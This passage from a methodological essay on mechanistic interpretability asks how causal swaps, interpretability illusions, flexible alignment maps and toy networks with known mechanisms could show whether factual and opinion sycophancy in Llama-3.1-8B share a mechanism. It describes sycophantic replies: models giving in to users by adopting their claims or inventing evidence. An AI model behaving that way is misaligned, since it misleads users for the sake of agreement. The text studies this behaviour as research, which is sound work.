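*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison for grammar. The researchers trained interventions on a construction in one language, tested them in another, and measured the effect relative to the effect within a language. The interventions consistently transferred between languages, with effects significantly different from the controls, and the researchers concluded that the models have shared subspaces for syntax. Tang's mostly negative results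 concern a rule that differs between English and Mandarin, so both studies may be right.

### When a swap misleads

A swap can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the network's three hidden entries are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero.

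Swapping from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two entries, changes the hidden entries from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, but the swap produces it through the second entry, which is inactive in normal use. The first entry differs between the two inputs, and the swap writes part of that difference into the second entry, which affects the output.

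Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of identifying indirect objects. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that controls which of two names the model prefers. Swapping along it weakened the preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although swapping all of the layer's activations strengthened that preference by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that space have no effect on the layer's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction they found in the residual stream passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

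This problem could make a transfer test falsely suggest either a shared mechanism or separate ones. A direction of this kind might change replies about both facts and opinions even though the model normally uses no common signal. Or a direction found on facts might rely on an ineffective entry that varies with factual sycophancy but not with opinion sycophancy. Swaps along that direction would then work among factual conversations and fail among opinion conversations, even if the mechanism were the same.

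Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that rotating the three-entry network's hidden layer makes the supposedly illusory direction the genuine one. Whoever is right, a sycophancy study can run both checks, swapping the whole component and repeating the direction swap without the ineffective part of the direction.

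A more general problem is that a flexible enough search method can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for methods whose alignment map, the function that converts activations into the coordinates that researchers swap, can be any reversible function. In distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation. The proof requires some fairly weak assumptions, including that every layer preserves all the information about the input.

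They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. A small neural network used as the map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The scores came from held-out examples, so testing on new prompts isn't enough to rule out such maps.

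A flexible enough map would fit the algorithm with Y and the one with Y_F and Y_O equally well, so the test could not distinguish between them. Researchers should therefore commit to a simple map in advance and run the same search on a copy of Llama with random weights. But if the simple map is a rotation, and Llama stores a shared signal in a way that no rotation can isolate, swaps between subtypes may fail and look like evidence of separation.

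### Layers, seeds and models

Repeating the swaps at every layer would help distinguish the accounts. Suppose swaps within each subtype start to work at layer 10, but swaps between subtypes don't work until layer 20. Between those layers, each subtype would have a signal that affects its own replies and not the other's, which the cue and strength accounts can't easily explain. The overlap account could explain it if both signals feed a shared decision from layer 20 on. If both kinds of swap start to work at layer 10, the separation account would be hard to defend. If swaps between subtypes work only in the last few layers, that would be weak evidence against separation, because separate mechanisms could still share an output stage.

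The claim determines what else researchers should repeat. For a claim about Llama-3.1-8B alone, the main uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, so researchers should repeat the experiment with new conversations. Baez and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, but these did not change the model's weights. To claim that this kind of training tends to produce separate mechanisms, researchers would need to test several models that differ only in their training seed. Retraining Llama many times is too expensive for most researchers, but they could retrain a much smaller model or repeat only the later stages of training.

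A claim about language models in general needs evidence from different model families, because related models shouldn't count as independent evidence. In Tang's study, the four models in which the Mandarin direction had no effect were all versions of Qwen2.5, so the four results may reflect one fact about how that family stores Mandarin grammar.

### Beyond the rate of giving in

A count of how often a model gives in leaves out most of the information in its replies. *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* points out that researchers studying single patients have long examined types of error as well as accuracy, and associations between tasks as well as dissociations. In one case it cites, performance on words was associated with performance on pictures, while performance on language tasks that don't depend on meaning was dissociated from both. That combination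 suggested damage to memory for meanings, which no single pair of tasks could have shown.

A model can give in by apologizing and adopting the user's claim, inventing evidence for it, or retreating to the position that people disagree. If a weak erasure produces more invented evidence on facts and more retreats on opinions, that is some evidence against a single mechanism, provided both kinds of reply are equally available in both subtypes. Researchers could also vary the pressure by having the user repeat the objection, claim expertise or sound upset. Under the cue and strength accounts, these changes should usually move both subtypes in the same direction. If claimed expertise mattered only for facts and distress only for opinions, the overlap and separation accounts would become more plausible.

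### Networks with known mechanisms

The error rate of each of these tests is unknown until researchers try it on networks whose mechanisms they already know. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for circuits, using small transformers that copied by one rule and recalled by another. Trying the tests on networks whose behaviors share a mechanism is just as important.

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 2 gives 1. Each network learned the task in two "languages" that used different tokens for the same numbers. Across 20 networks, the two languages' answers occupied closely overlapping subspaces. But the activations for the same answer in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of only 0.015, and the output weights for one language could not identify answers given in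 the other.

Addition alone doesn't determine which number is which. If we double every number, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is also true, and addition modulo 113 allows 12,656 such relabelings. A network can therefore add correctly in both languages without matching each number in one language to the same number in the other. When Riemenschneider and Frank also trained networks to pick the larger of two numbers, only the true correspondence fit both tasks, and the average cosine rose to 0.843.

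A researcher who compared directions in the addition-only networks would probably conclude that the languages had separate mechanisms, but a comparison of subspaces would suggest that they shared one. The cosine between the directions was near zero because nothing in the training tied the two sets of labels together. Something similar could happen in a language model that learned about facts and opinions from different texts.

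For sycophancy, researchers could train 20 small networks to fit each of the four accounts, confirm their structure by direct ablation, and give them to colleagues who don't know which account each network fits. Suppose the colleagues test the networks and conclude "separate" for 17 of the 20 with separate mechanisms, 3 of the 20 with one mechanism and different cues, and 10 of the 20 with partial overlap. In Davies's terms, a verdict of "separate" would have a likelihood ratio of 17/3, or about 5.7, against the cue account, but only 1.7 against the overlap account. The same verdict on Llama would be fairly good evidence that surface cues weren't responsible for the failed transfer, but almost no evidence that the mechanisms were fully separate rather than partially overlapping.

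These ratios apply to Llama only if the tests have similar error rates in Llama and in small networks. Researchers could check this by adding components to copies of Llama. One copy would get a single component that raises agreement on both facts and opinions. Another would get two components, one that raises agreement on facts and one that raises it on opinions. If the test results don't distinguish the two copies, they can't establish how many mechanisms the original Llama has.
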